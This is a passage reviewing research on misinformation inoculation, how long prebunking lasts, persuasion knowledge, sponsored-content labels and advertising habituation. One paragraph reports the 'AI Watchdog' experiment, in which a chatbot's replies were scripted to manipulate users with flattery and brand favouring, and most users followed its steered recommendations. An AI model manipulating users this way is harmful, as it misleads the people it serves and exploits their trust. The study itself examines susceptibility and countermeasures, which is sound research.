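Learning to recognise manipulation may not make people better at telling truth from falsehood. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 participants. They took headlines based on real examples of true and false news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. People who watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation became better at recognising it, as earlier studies had found, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

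The explanation lies partly in how much more common a technique is in false messages than in true ones. Suppose that one headline in ten is false, and that 60 percent of false headlines and 20 percent of true ones use emotional manipulation. Out of 1,000 headlines, 60 false ones and 180 true ones would use it. A reader who rejected all of these would throw out three true headlines for each false one, even though false headlines are three times as likely to use manipulation. If it were equally common in both, spotting it would not help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

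The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of test items. In several of the Bad News experiments, the researchers took the true headlines from real news but wrote the false ones to illustrate the techniques that the game teaches, so a player who recognised a technique had also recognised a falsehood. Pennycook and colleagues criticise many earlier studies for asking people to identify techniques in made-up posts that made no true or false claim, which could not show whether beliefs became more accurate. But with their own headlines, spotting a technique could do little to help people tell true from false. In real news, the link between techniques and falsehood must fall somewhere between the Bad News tests and Pennycook's headlines, and how much lessons on techniques help depends on how strong that link is.

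Pennycook and colleagues did find that people's discernment improved when the video was combined with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether content is accurate. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. Plausibly, the video taught people what to look for, and the reminder made clear that the purpose was to judge accuracy. Lewandowsky co-wrote this paper too, so the disagreement is not simply between the inventors of prebunking and their critics.

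Lu and colleagues' figures also suggest that people need more than a lesson on techniques to recognise the truth. These lessons reduced belief in misinformation about as much as refutations of particular claims did, but they hardly affected belief in true information (d = 0.04), while refutations raised it (d = 0.40). This makes sense, since a refutation usually supplies the correct facts and a lesson on false dilemmas does not.

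A fair test of these lessons would also measure whether people notice manipulation, not just whether they can tell true from false. The pension adviser who hid the fifteen-year lock-in said nothing false, but it would have helped his client to notice that he was choosing which facts to mention. Go Viral!'s developers came closer to measuring this skill by asking players how manipulative a post was. Noticing manipulation helps the client, however, only if she then acts differently.

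A small experiment on chatbots suggests that this can't be taken for granted. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI system whose replies contained scripted manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Eighty percent never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants without any help followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the AI steered them towards. Briefing people on the techniques beforehand did not reduce this significantly. Brief warnings during the conversation reduced it to 53.7 percent, yet the people who received them flagged no more manipulation than the others. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged slightly more manipulative replies but followed the recommendations just as often. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a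 modest benefit from the briefing.

### Techniques that the lesson left out

Roozenbeek and van der Linden hoped that the game Bad News would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation. The usual tests make it hard to tell whether the game protects people against techniques it does not teach. In their first study, each of the three false items illustrated a technique from the game. In a later series of experiments by the same group, every test included a false headline for each of the game's six techniques. Good results on such tests show at most that people can recognise a technique they know in a new message.

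Some evidence supports that narrower kind of transfer. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that players became more resistant to real misinformation that had spread widely on social media, so the effect is not confined to posts that researchers invented. But the effect can vary a good deal between sets of messages. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, suspicion rose by d = 0.39 among players who rated one set of headlines and by only 0.07 among those who rated another.

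*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* had a less encouraging result when it tested whether inoculation transfers from one side of an argument to the other. An inoculation that drew attention to accuracy improved people's recognition of false statements in favour of delaying climate action by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but made no meaningful difference to how well they judged false statements in favour of climate action. It did not make them worse at judging true statements, so the effect here was small and specific, without general suspicion. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

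Inoculation can also teach something broader than a list of techniques. In *Teach a Person to Think*, Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues (2023) inoculated people against failing to think open-mindedly, that is, to look for reasons they might be wrong. They reported that participants became better at telling true news from false and believed less in conspiracy theories. This habit doesn't depend on knowing which trick is coming, so it might still help when a manipulator changes technique. But the results come from a conference abstract by the group that developed the games, and they tested people on familiar kinds of misinformation, not on a persuader who was adapting to them.

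## How long protection lasts and whether it works outside the laboratory

Researchers have mostly tested prebunking within minutes of the lesson. In ordinary life, a woman might watch a video on emotional manipulation in March and see a manipulative post in June while scrolling, with nobody asking her to judge it. The video helps her only if she remembers it without being prompted.

### How fast the effect fades

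*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States that measured how protection fades over time. The researchers compared a written message, the game Bad News and a short video, and tested people straight away and after delays of up to 29 days.

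The written message addressed one false claim, that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. It stated the scientific consensus and warned people about misleading petitions that deny it. Participants read such a petition either immediately or after a delay, and estimated what share of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change (the right answer is 97 percent). In the immediate test, the average estimate was 92 percent among people who had read the message and 80 percent among people who had done a word-sorting task instead. After 29 days, the gap had shrunk from more than 12 points to about 5.

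The table gives the effect of each format, as Cohen's d, compared with people who had no lesson.

| Format | What people judged | Right after | 8–9 days | 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | How far scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News | How reliable misleading posts are | 0.78 | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 30-second video | Which posts are manipulative | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

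The written message lost about half of its effect in the first eight days, but only another seventh of the original effect in the next three weeks. If it had kept fading at the early rate, the effect after 29 days would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.28. Hermann Ebbinghaus published forgetting curves of this shape in 1885. Any estimate of how many people in a population are still resistant depends on whether the curve flattens, and three measurements with wide margins of error are not enough to be sure.

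The game's effect shrank faster. After nine days its true size could have been anywhere from zero to 0.5. Because many players had dropped out, the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, which made a small remaining effect hard to detect.

The comparison slightly favours the message, because its readers had to remember only one fact, while players had to recognise six techniques in posts on many subjects. Maertens and colleagues also think that specific content is easier to remember and recognise later. If so, the lessons that last longest may be the easiest to get around, since a manipulator can replace a claim more easily than a technique.

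The video's effect seems to have faded little in a month. But participants in that experiment had also taken a test right after watching it, which probably helped the effect last.

### A test can work as a booster

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reported earlier experiments on the game Bad News. In the first, people who rated headlines at regular intervals after playing kept the game's effect for at least three months. In the second, which left out the regular tests, the effect faded within two months and was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment found no sign that people were simply remembering their answers to particular headlines.

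*Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) compared people who judged a set of posts right after watching an inoculation video with people who only watched the video. Two days later, the tested group was still better than an untrained group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but the untested group was not (d = 0.01). A second experiment, with a game instead of a video, gave very similar results.

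The test made people practise what they had just learned, which strengthens memory. Someone who sees the video as an advert gets no such practice, so the laboratory figures may greatly overstate how long an advert works. Maertens and colleagues report that the video's effect lost statistical significance within two weeks when nothing refreshed it.

Repeated testing also makes a more recent result harder to interpret. PERIL, an American University lab that studies extremism, tested short videos on the techniques behind antisemitic claims. It published the results in August 2026 in its own brief, *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, without peer review. In the first of the brief's two studies, 2,394 adults watched either a video on Holocaust distortion or no video. The video taught viewers to recognise manufactured doubt, the trick of raising misleading questions about settled facts.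 The test post used the same trick on a subject unrelated to antisemitism.

| Share who recognised the trick | Right after | About 2 weeks | About 4½ weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a video | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| Watched nothing | 43% | 58% | 63% |

The gap shrank from 29 points to 12 because the people who had watched nothing improved by 20 points, not because the viewers got worse. The non-viewers may have learned something from each round of questions, or those who were worst at the test may have stopped taking part. PERIL gives no drop-out figures that would help to tell which. The study shows that people who watched a video and then took three tests did somewhat better than people who only took the tests.

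PERIL also reports that 57 percent of the viewers no longer remembered the video after four and a half weeks, yet still did better than people who had never seen one. If this result holds, it suggests that a skill can outlast the memory of learning it. In the second study, with 3,698 adults, videos on three other techniques all improved recognition. But one of them, about blaming a whole group for what some members do, also made the antisemitic claim seem slightly more credible. PERIL found the same effect when it retested the video and when it tried a slightly altered script. Despite this and the missing drop-out figures, it describes prebunking as ready for large-scale use.

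A clearly labelled AI presenter taught people to recognise manipulation as well as a human presenter did, although viewers liked and trusted it less. Defenders could therefore make new lessons cheaply and fast, which could matter if manipulators change techniques quickly. The effect of the shortest AI video, about 20 seconds long, did not last as well.

### Forgetting or lost motivation

McGuire's theory suggests that resistance fades because people stop feeling threatened and lose the motivation to defend their beliefs. Maertens and colleagues (2025) argue that forgetting explains more of the decline. They gave participants a 12-question test on the lesson's content and separately asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation.

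Their best evidence comes from booster lessons given eight or nine days after the first. People who read the climate message twice remembered it much better after 29 days than those who read it once (d = 0.74), but they were no more motivated. Their resistance was somewhat higher (0.48 against 0.28), though that difference could be due to chance.

For the video, the researchers tried three boosters. One repeated the explanation of emotional manipulation without a warning, another used emotional music to warn of manipulation without explaining it, and the third was the original video again. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the explanation, 0.26 with the warning, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.23 with no booster. Across the experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson tended to resist manipulation better, and memory predicted resistance better than motivation did.

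The warning video did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), which weakens the case against motivation. The experiment can't show what would happen if a booster did restore motivation. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, John Banas, a reviewer who had co-written the main meta-analysis of inoculation, doubted that a warning alone was ever going to work, since it gave people nothing to think through. Maertens and colleagues added this objection to their discussion.

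Some of their own results also fit poorly with the idea that protection fades because people forget. The repeated video improved memory slightly more than the explanation did (d = 0.33 against 0.27), but it seemed to help people less at spotting manipulation. In the experiment with Bad News, playing a five-minute version of the game nine days later clearly improved memory, but after 29 days there was still no clear effect on players' ratings of misleading posts. Memory and resistance could also be linked because attentive people both remember more and judge better. Forgetting is the better-supported explanation, particularly given Capewell and colleagues' result, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the decay.

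### Campaigns on YouTube and Instagram

The first large field test was a YouTube campaign that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran with academic researchers, who published the results in 2022. About 5.4 million users in the United States were shown an inoculation video as an advert, and almost a million of them watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked a random 30 percent of the viewers, and a group who had not seen the video, a voluntary question about a made-up post. The study had 22,632 participants, according to The Communication Initiative. The videos improved recognition of the manipulation technique by about 5 to 10 percent, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. The test did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond the first day.

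Their own study tested the idea on Instagram and measured its effects over a much longer period. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second advert to 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. It warned of emotional manipulation and gave an invented example of fearmongering, a headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. Between one and ten days later, a poll showed users a made-up headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the viewers who answered, 59.6 percent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2 percent of a comparison group. Five months later the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent, so the gap was still about 22 points.

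Instagram's advertising tools do not allow random assignment, so the researchers assigned users by birth month. Users who had given April, July or October as their month of birth formed the comparison group and did not get the advert. This made the study a quasi-experiment, meaning that something other than chance decided who got the treatment. Birth month is a sensible substitute for chance because it presumably has no bearing on how well people spot manipulation.

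The next step was flawed because the researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, about 12 percent of the users it reached, and applied no similar filter to the comparison group. They therefore compared people willing to spend ten seconds on an advert about manipulation with users in general. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated users may have been more likely to watch.

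Selection could also explain why the effect lasted. If the viewers were already better at the question, they would still be better five months later, even if they remembered nothing from the video, and no poll before the video rules this out. In both February and July, the viewers were also about three times as likely as the comparison group to click on a link to learn more, as one would expect if they had been more interested in the subject all along. Selection would have to be strong to produce the whole 21-point gap, so part of the gain is probably real. But even if all of it was real, the average gain among everyone the advert reached was only about 2.6 points, assuming that people who skipped the video learned nothing.

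The one-question poll also contained no honest headline, so it can't separate discernment from response bias. Untrained users scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that something about the question led them to the wrong answer. Fewer than 1 percent of the users who got the poll responded.

Three of the five authors work for Reality Team, the American non-profit that helped design the campaign. Jigsaw paid for both the campaign and the study, and has funded research by the other two authors. The paper declares all this, but an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the five-month figure.

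### Why estimates of durability differ

Estimates of how long a video works range from less than two days to five months. Much of the difference comes from what researchers ask people to do. On Instagram, users only had to choose between two labels. In Maertens and colleagues' video experiments, people rated ten posts, and the researchers had written each news story in a manipulative and a neutral version, so people could not improve their scores by being suspicious of everything. A viewer might well remember the word "fearmongering" for months and still fail the harder rating test.

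Follow-up studies also lose many of their participants. In Maertens and colleagues' experiments with the written message and the game, nearly half did not return for the test after 29 days, and in the main video experiment 60 percent dropped out. The losses were similar across groups, so comparisons between groups are reasonably fair among the people who stayed. But those people may not be typical. They were 53 years old on average, while the samples in the two earlier video experiments, recruited in the same way, averaged 46. People who return for a third survey are probably also more conscientious and may remember a lesson better, so protection could fade faster in the general population than the curve suggests.

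On Instagram, the viewers and the comparison group each gave 403 answers in February. In July, the comparison group gave 432 and the viewers only 244. If mainly the interested viewers still answered, the gap between the two groups' results could have held steady even if most viewers had forgotten the lesson.

The review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* (2025) found that, in the few studies that had tested durability, effects lasted only with repeated lessons and regular tests, which a one-off campaign does not provide.

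### When nobody asks

Asking people whether a post is manipulative reminds them to look for manipulation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) removed that reminder by having 3,832 people, across four experiments, scroll through a simulated social media feed in which they could like and share posts. Partway through, they had to watch either the inoculation video on emotional language or an unrelated video before they could continue. Those who watched the inoculation video therefore saw the remaining posts within minutes of the lesson.

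In the two experiments with real tweets, the video had essentially no effect on how often people liked or shared emotional tweets, or on how long they looked at them. In the third, the feed contained invented posts that used several manipulation techniques, and the video made no reliable difference there either. In the fourth, every post came from the set written to test emotional manipulation, and viewers shared fewer of the manipulative ones, but the effect was small (d = 0.16).

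One objection to the results with real tweets, which the researchers partly anticipate, is that someone who has learned the lesson well may still share an emotional post if it is truthful. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because prebunking researchers wrote its posts to contain clear examples of the technique. A plausible explanation is that a feed devoted to one technique keeps reminding people of the lesson, while a mixed feed does not. The fraud victims in Yamanashi who knew the scam well but never thought of it during the call may also have lacked a reminder.

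If so, forgetting is only part of the problem. Boosters can refresh a lesson, but people in these experiments seldom used it even when it was fresh. This explanation fits an earlier finding by Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, that an inoculation video improved people's judgement of headlines only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

Another simulated feed gave a more favourable result. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 posts about health, politics and finance, half of them real misinformation that fact-checkers had identified. Participants could react to, share or report the posts. The researchers first gave people a short training session that warned them about misinformation and then taught them what to look for in a post. They concluded that the training gave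 protection. Its lesson differed from the one in the earlier study, and the feed contained far more misinformation than most people meet, so the two results need not conflict.

*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports on two advertising campaigns that the inventors of the videos also ran on Twitter, now X, in 2021 and 2022. They drew up a list of 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation. Some users were meant to see a 30-second video on emotional manipulation, and others a video about how children learn. The researchers then tracked what the users posted and retweeted, and found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of the links each group posted led to unreliable news sites.

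This null result is weak evidence that the video fails. To protect privacy, Twitter targeted only about 30 percent of the accounts on an advertiser's list, chosen at random, and perhaps a quarter of those users got the advert. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5 percent of the people on their list saw a video. If it had cut angry posts by a tenth among those who saw it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1 percent, a change easily lost in ordinary variation. A follow-up survey might have helped, but it got only 68 valid answers.

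The researchers also showed that comparing the hours or days before and after the campaign started gave different results depending on the length of the period. Some periods gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions, so someone who picked the period after seeing the results could have reported that the campaign worked.

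## Persuasion knowledge: learning what persuaders are up to

People learn most of what they know about persuasion from ordinary life, such as by buying things they regret, working in shops and hearing friends complain about a pushy estate agent. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994) criticised researchers for ignoring this knowledge and described how people build it up and use it. They focused on what the person being persuaded thinks is going on, whereas most earlier studies had asked which messages work.

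### What the target and the persuader know

Suppose a woman tries on a coat and the salesman tells her the colour suits her perfectly. In the model, she is the target and he is the agent, and each draws on three kinds of knowledge. Her topic knowledge covers what coats cost, how long they last and whether this one is warm enough. Her agent knowledge covers the salesman, the shop and salesmen in general. Her persuasion knowledge covers how salesmen try to influence customers, which of their methods work, which are fair and how a customer can respond. He also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge, and his third kind is what he knows about customers like her.

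Friestad and Wright call what she does with this knowledge coping, which is broader than resisting. She came for a warm coat at a fair price. If she takes the compliment as a sign that he is keen to sell, she may ask for a discount, but if she sees it as good manners, she may pay full price and leave happy. The model therefore implies that people respond differently once they think someone is trying to persuade them, not that people who know more about persuasion are harder to persuade.

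### The change of meaning

At first the woman takes the compliment as the salesman's opinion of the coat, and it counts in the coat's favour. Then she hears him tell another customer that a coat of a different colour suits her perfectly too. She stops treating the compliment as evidence about the coat and starts to think about the salesman instead. She may also doubt what he said earlier about the quality of the wool. When an assistant in a shoe shop praises her taste a week later, she immediately suspects a sales technique.

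Friestad and Wright use "change of meaning" for the moment when a person comes to see a familiar act as a persuasion technique. This can come from experience. Someone who meets several salespeople who all mention sharing her home town or hobby may conclude that stressing similarity is a technique. It can also come from being told about the technique, which is what public exposure depends on. In some experiments, reading an article that described an act as a persuasion technique was enough to make people see it as one.

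A change of meaning applies to a kind of act, so it should transfer more widely than the refutation of one argument. The woman can now recognise flattery about shoes, and perhaps flattery from a colleague who wants a favour. But the assistant in the shoe shop may really have admired her taste. In the model, persuasion knowledge includes any belief about persuaders, right or wrong, so someone who suspects a trick behind every kindness has plenty of it. A change of meaning can therefore shift response bias without improving discernment.

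### How the knowledge grows

Friestad and Wright claimed that people keep developing persuasion knowledge throughout their lives, and that it is also passed on through a culture, so a person can be wary of a technique she has never met. Some support for the cultural part comes from *Persuasion Knowledge* (Friestad and Wright, 1995), which compared what lay people and consumer researchers believe about how television advertising works. The two groups shared many basic beliefs, with some differences. Lay people thought, for example, that it is harder to make viewers feel a connection with an advert than to get their attention, and that the connection matters more. They may have absorbed such ideas from the people around them, but both groups had also watched a lot of television and might have reached the same conclusions separately.

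The claim about lifelong growth is harder to test. Buvár (2021), in *Reklám és meggyőzési tudatosság* ("Advertising and persuasion awareness"), reviewed publications from 2015 to 2020 and found that the vast majority were experiments on situational persuasion knowledge, the knowledge that comes to mind in a particular encounter. Experiments that show people using this knowledge can't show whether it builds up over decades.

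The growth of persuasion knowledge is clearest in childhood. Most children can recognise a television commercial from the age of five, according to the encyclopedia entry *Children's understanding of persuasion* (2019), but they only start to understand between the ages of eight and twelve that it is trying to sell them something or change their minds. Adults can also recognise an advert without thinking about its purpose.

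### Why busy people miss the motive

A person may know all about sales techniques and still not think of them while a salesman is talking. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that people use what they know only after they suspect a motive behind the behaviour. That depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. For instance, the motive behind a salesman's compliment is obvious before the customer pays but not after.

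Campbell and Kirmani compared customers who were busy dealing with a salesperson with observers who had nothing else to do. When the salesperson's motive was easy to think of, both groups suspected it. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less suspicious than the observers and judged the salesperson more sincere. A customer has to follow the conversation, think of replies and stay polite, which leaves less attention for working out what the salesperson wants.

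This is another reason to ask someone else before paying. A daughter whose mother tells her about a fraudster's call is in the observer's position. She also has an advantage because the caller posed as her mother's son, and people don't usually look for sales techniques when their own son calls in distress. An impostor who pretends to be someone with nothing to sell can keep the target from using her persuasion knowledge at all.

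Marketing researchers have found many cues that lead people to look for a hidden motive, including flattery, an obviously biased source, an expensive option selected by default, and a product that appears in a film for no reason related to the story. A company's promise to give part of the price to charity can have the same effect, even though the charity does get the money. People focused on avoiding losses seem more prone to suspicion than people focused on potential gains, even when both groups think equally hard about the message.

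### How much awareness changes opinions

Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) pooled more than 25 years of research on the model in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*. In most studies, persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and view marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings varied considerably.

Studies of labels on disguised advertising give more precise evidence. Companies pay for articles, videos and posts that look like ordinary content, and regulators in Europe and the United States have pressed for labels such as "advertisement" or "#spon". Researchers can measure a label's effect by showing two groups the same content and labelling it for only one of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers with 278,791 respondents in total.

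They report each effect as a correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the label makes no difference. For two groups of equal size, r converts into Cohen's d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For example, an r of −0.11 converts to a d of −0.22 / 0.994, or about −0.22. The table shows the main results with this conversion added.

| What the researchers measured | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
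| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Trust in the message or its source | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Liking for the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Labels made people clearly more aware of advertising, but they changed opinions only about half as much. The effect on people's intentions was too small to distinguish from zero, even with 137,601 people, by far the largest sample in the table. These were stated intentions, not purchases. All the effects may be slightly overstated, because Eisend and colleagues adjusted them upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

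Eisend and colleagues then estimated that people liked a brand less when they understood that the content aimed to persuade them, while recognising it as advertising made practically no difference. One standard deviation more understanding went with about 0.33 of a standard deviation less liking. A label raised understanding by about 0.53, so it would be expected to lower liking by about 0.17 (0.53 × 0.33), which is close to the 0.22 in the table. So even people who understand what an advert is for lower their opinion of the brand only modestly.

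People who recognised the content as advertising also remembered the brand better, and people who remembered the brand liked it slightly more. A label that readers notice but don't think about may therefore do little more than help them remember the brand.

The researchers randomized only the label, so the later steps in this chain are correlations. A person who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to accuse it of manipulation. Most of these correlations are also based on three to eleven results each.

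### When labels work better or worse

Labels that contained the word "advertising" affected recognition about twice as strongly as labels without it (r = 0.42 against 0.20), and labels that mentioned the intention to persuade affected understanding about twice as strongly as labels that didn't (0.45 against 0.20). The labels that mentioned persuasion also lowered liking for the brand somewhat more, though that difference could be due to chance.

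Labels helped children and adolescents much less than adults. The effect on recognition of advertising was r = 0.30 for adults and 0.02 for minors. Labels also lowered adults' liking for the brand, while minors' liking rose slightly. Only a few results come from minors, but they fit what psychologists know about children's understanding of advertising.

A label after the content lowered liking for the brand far more than a label at any other time (r = −0.35 against −0.05). Eisend and colleagues had expected this because they thought late labels would activate more persuasion knowledge, but people understood the persuasive intention about equally well whether the label came afterwards (0.28) or at another time (0.25). Another explanation is that people resent finding out afterwards that they were taken in by an advert. This is only a guess, because the evidence on late labels and understanding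 is thin, with five results.

The effect of labels on liking also shrank over the years the studies cover, while their effects on awareness stayed the same. Perhaps people came to see paid content as normal, so they still learned from the label that someone was trying to influence them but minded less. Later studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the brands or websites they used.

### What researchers count as persuasion knowledge

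Researchers use "persuasion knowledge" to mean several things, including recognising content as advertising and understanding its purpose. In the labelling studies, these two correlated only 0.34, so one accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Some researchers treat persuasion knowledge as a lasting trait that some people have more of, while most study what comes to mind in a single encounter. Buvár also noted how much methods differed between publications.

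The inconsistency makes it harder to tell whether recognising a technique makes people resist it. In the labelling studies, suspicion of a hidden motive counted as knowledge, while scepticism and critical thinking counted as resistance. Someone in a distrustful mood would score high on both, so part of the link between knowledge and resistance may come from measuring one attitude twice. All the content in these experiments was also sponsored, so a participant who called everything advertising would have scored perfectly, just as a suspicious player could do well on a test with only false headlines.

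Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, take a more favourable view of the field. They see the effects found in traditional advertising as a major strength, and ask for better theory to explain them. They also want researchers to study content marketing, the articles and videos that firms publish to attract customers.

Both views can be right. Most of the results point the same way, so inconsistent measures are not a good reason to dismiss the research. They do make it hard to say what causes the effect, and theory would help with that. Isaac and Calder suggest considering dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Recognising an advert might be quick, while working out what the advertiser wants takes effort. That would explain why measures of the two agree so poorly and why Campbell and Kirmani's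 busy customers missed less obvious motives. It would also mean that researchers should stop treating the two as one kind of knowledge.

### Why people who know may still give in

People sometimes recognise a technique and go along with it for good reason. A shop that displays its competitors' prices is trying to persuade customers, but the comparison is useful if it is accurate. Experiments have found that thinking about a persuader's methods can make people trust the persuader more when the methods are credible. A discerning person should respond this way, but researchers who treat every loss of trust as successful resistance would count it as a failure.

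Other people fail to resist because they think the technique won't work on them. People tend to believe they are harder to persuade than their peers. Someone can therefore learn how a technique works, agree that it is effective and still see no reason to be on guard. Most of the fraud victims in Nagano had thought they would not be fooled.

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the illusion of invulnerability*, studied this problem with adverts that appeal to authority. A heart specialist who recommends a heart drug is a legitimate authority, while an actor who plays a heart specialist on television is not. In the first of three studies, the researchers gave people a lesson in resisting deceptive appeals. Afterwards, adverts with illegitimate authorities persuaded them less, and adverts with legitimate ones persuaded them more. General suspicion would have made both kinds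 less persuasive, so this is good evidence that people's judgement had improved.

In the second study, the lesson also protected people against adverts it had not covered, and the protection lasted for some time and appeared outside the laboratory. But those adverts used the same technique the lesson had taught, so the study doesn't show that the lesson would help against a different one, such as a false deadline.

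In the third study, participants resisted most when the researchers dispelled their belief that they were immune by showing them that a false authority had fooled them. People warned that many fall for a trick can assume the warning applies to others, but proof that they have just fallen for it themselves is harder to dismiss. Late labels may have had such a strong effect on readers' opinions for a similar reason, although those readers had not taken part in any lesson.

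Even people who accept that a technique works on them may not be able to resist it. Many websites use designs, often called dark patterns, that steer visitors towards what the company wants. A site may hide the button for cancelling a subscription behind several pages, or make "accept all" large and bright and the refuse option small and grey. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues surveyed 406 people for *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of It* (2021) and found that they were generally aware that such designs could influence them, but that this awareness did not enable them to resist. Many respondents, especially younger ones, recognised the designs as manipulative but were unsure what harm they did. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how much more often people would have given in without this awareness.

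Part of the explanation may be that only some techniques depend on what people believe. A countdown clock on a shopping site works by making visitors believe that an offer is about to end. A visitor who knows that the clock restarts whenever she reloads the page has little reason to hurry. But a hidden cancel button takes a subscriber just as long to find when she knows why the company hid it. She may resent the manipulation and still keep the subscription for another month because she has no time to look.

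Flattery and fear probably lose some, but not all, of their effect when people recognize them as tactics. A compliment can please someone who knows it is calculated, and a parent who half suspects a fraud may still be frightened for her son. Public exposure should therefore work best against techniques that depend on a false belief. A persuader who expects people to learn has reason to choose techniques that still work on those who see through them.

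## Habituation to advertising and to warnings

People can stop responding to a message without ever working out what the sender wants. A commuter who passes the same shampoo poster every morning may stop noticing it within weeks, whatever she thinks of the company's motives. Online companies can record such changes daily in millions of people, and their experiments are among the few direct measurements of how fast a large population adapts to attempts to influence it.

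### Why people stop responding

Suppose clicks on an online shoe advert fall by half in a month. People may have become habituated to the advert after seeing it too often. They may have learned to skip the part of the page where adverts usually appear, which is often called banner blindness. Or they may still read the advert but no longer believe it, perhaps because they now understand the advertiser's motives, or because the last shoes they bought from an advert fell apart.

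An advertiser could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | New advert in the same place | Same advert where it doesn't look like advertising | Do people look at the advert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to one advert | Clicks recover | Clicks stay low | Less with each showing |
| Inattention to the format | Clicks stay low | Clicks recover | Seldom, even the first time |
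| Distrust of the claims | Clicks stay low | Clicks stay low | Yes, but they don't believe it |

Real declines usually mix these causes with another that the table leaves out and that is unrelated to resistance. The people who most want the shoes click first, so the advert increasingly reaches people who never wanted them. A break of a few months helps to separate this from habituation, because a tired viewer's interest can recover, while someone who has bought the shoes probably still won't need another pair.

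A response can also fade because people's initial confusion clears up. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com home page, where a button that opened the Mail app replaced one that opened Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent, but the gain shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think visitors kept clicking because they expected Outlook, and stopped once they learned what the button now did. Clicks on the neighbouring button rose by 27 percent, perhaps because confused visitors were checking whether the other buttons still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying people.

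### How Google separated learning from the immediate effect

Google's search-advertising group measured how experience changes people's readiness to click on the adverts beside search results. The group calls a fall in readiness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

An ordinary experiment compares two randomly chosen groups, one that sees the current page and one that sees a changed version, say with more adverts. The difference in clicks between the groups combines two effects. More adverts change the number of clicks on the first day, before anyone has learned anything. Over the following weeks, people may also become more or less inclined to click on any advert.

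The gap between the groups changes over time with the seasons and with other updates to Google's system, as well as with learning, and learning is often so small that these other changes can hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for them with statistical models, so they redesigned the experiment.

First, they showed both groups the same page for a period before the treatment and another after it. The period before checks that the groups behave alike to begin with. Then one group sees the changed page, usually for about three months, while the other sees the normal one. Afterwards both groups see the normal page, so any remaining difference between them must come from what the first group learned during those months.

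The drawback is that nobody sees a result until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group. Google tells users apart by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Each day, the researchers randomly drew new cookies from a large pool whose users almost always saw the normal page, and showed those users the changed page for that day only. On any day they could then compare people who had seen the changed page for weeks with people seeing it almost for the first time.

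Sadeghi and colleagues put the logic into a simple model. On a given day, the average number of clicks in each group is:

Long-treated group: α + β + τ + δ

Newly treated group: α + β + τ

Untreated group: α + β

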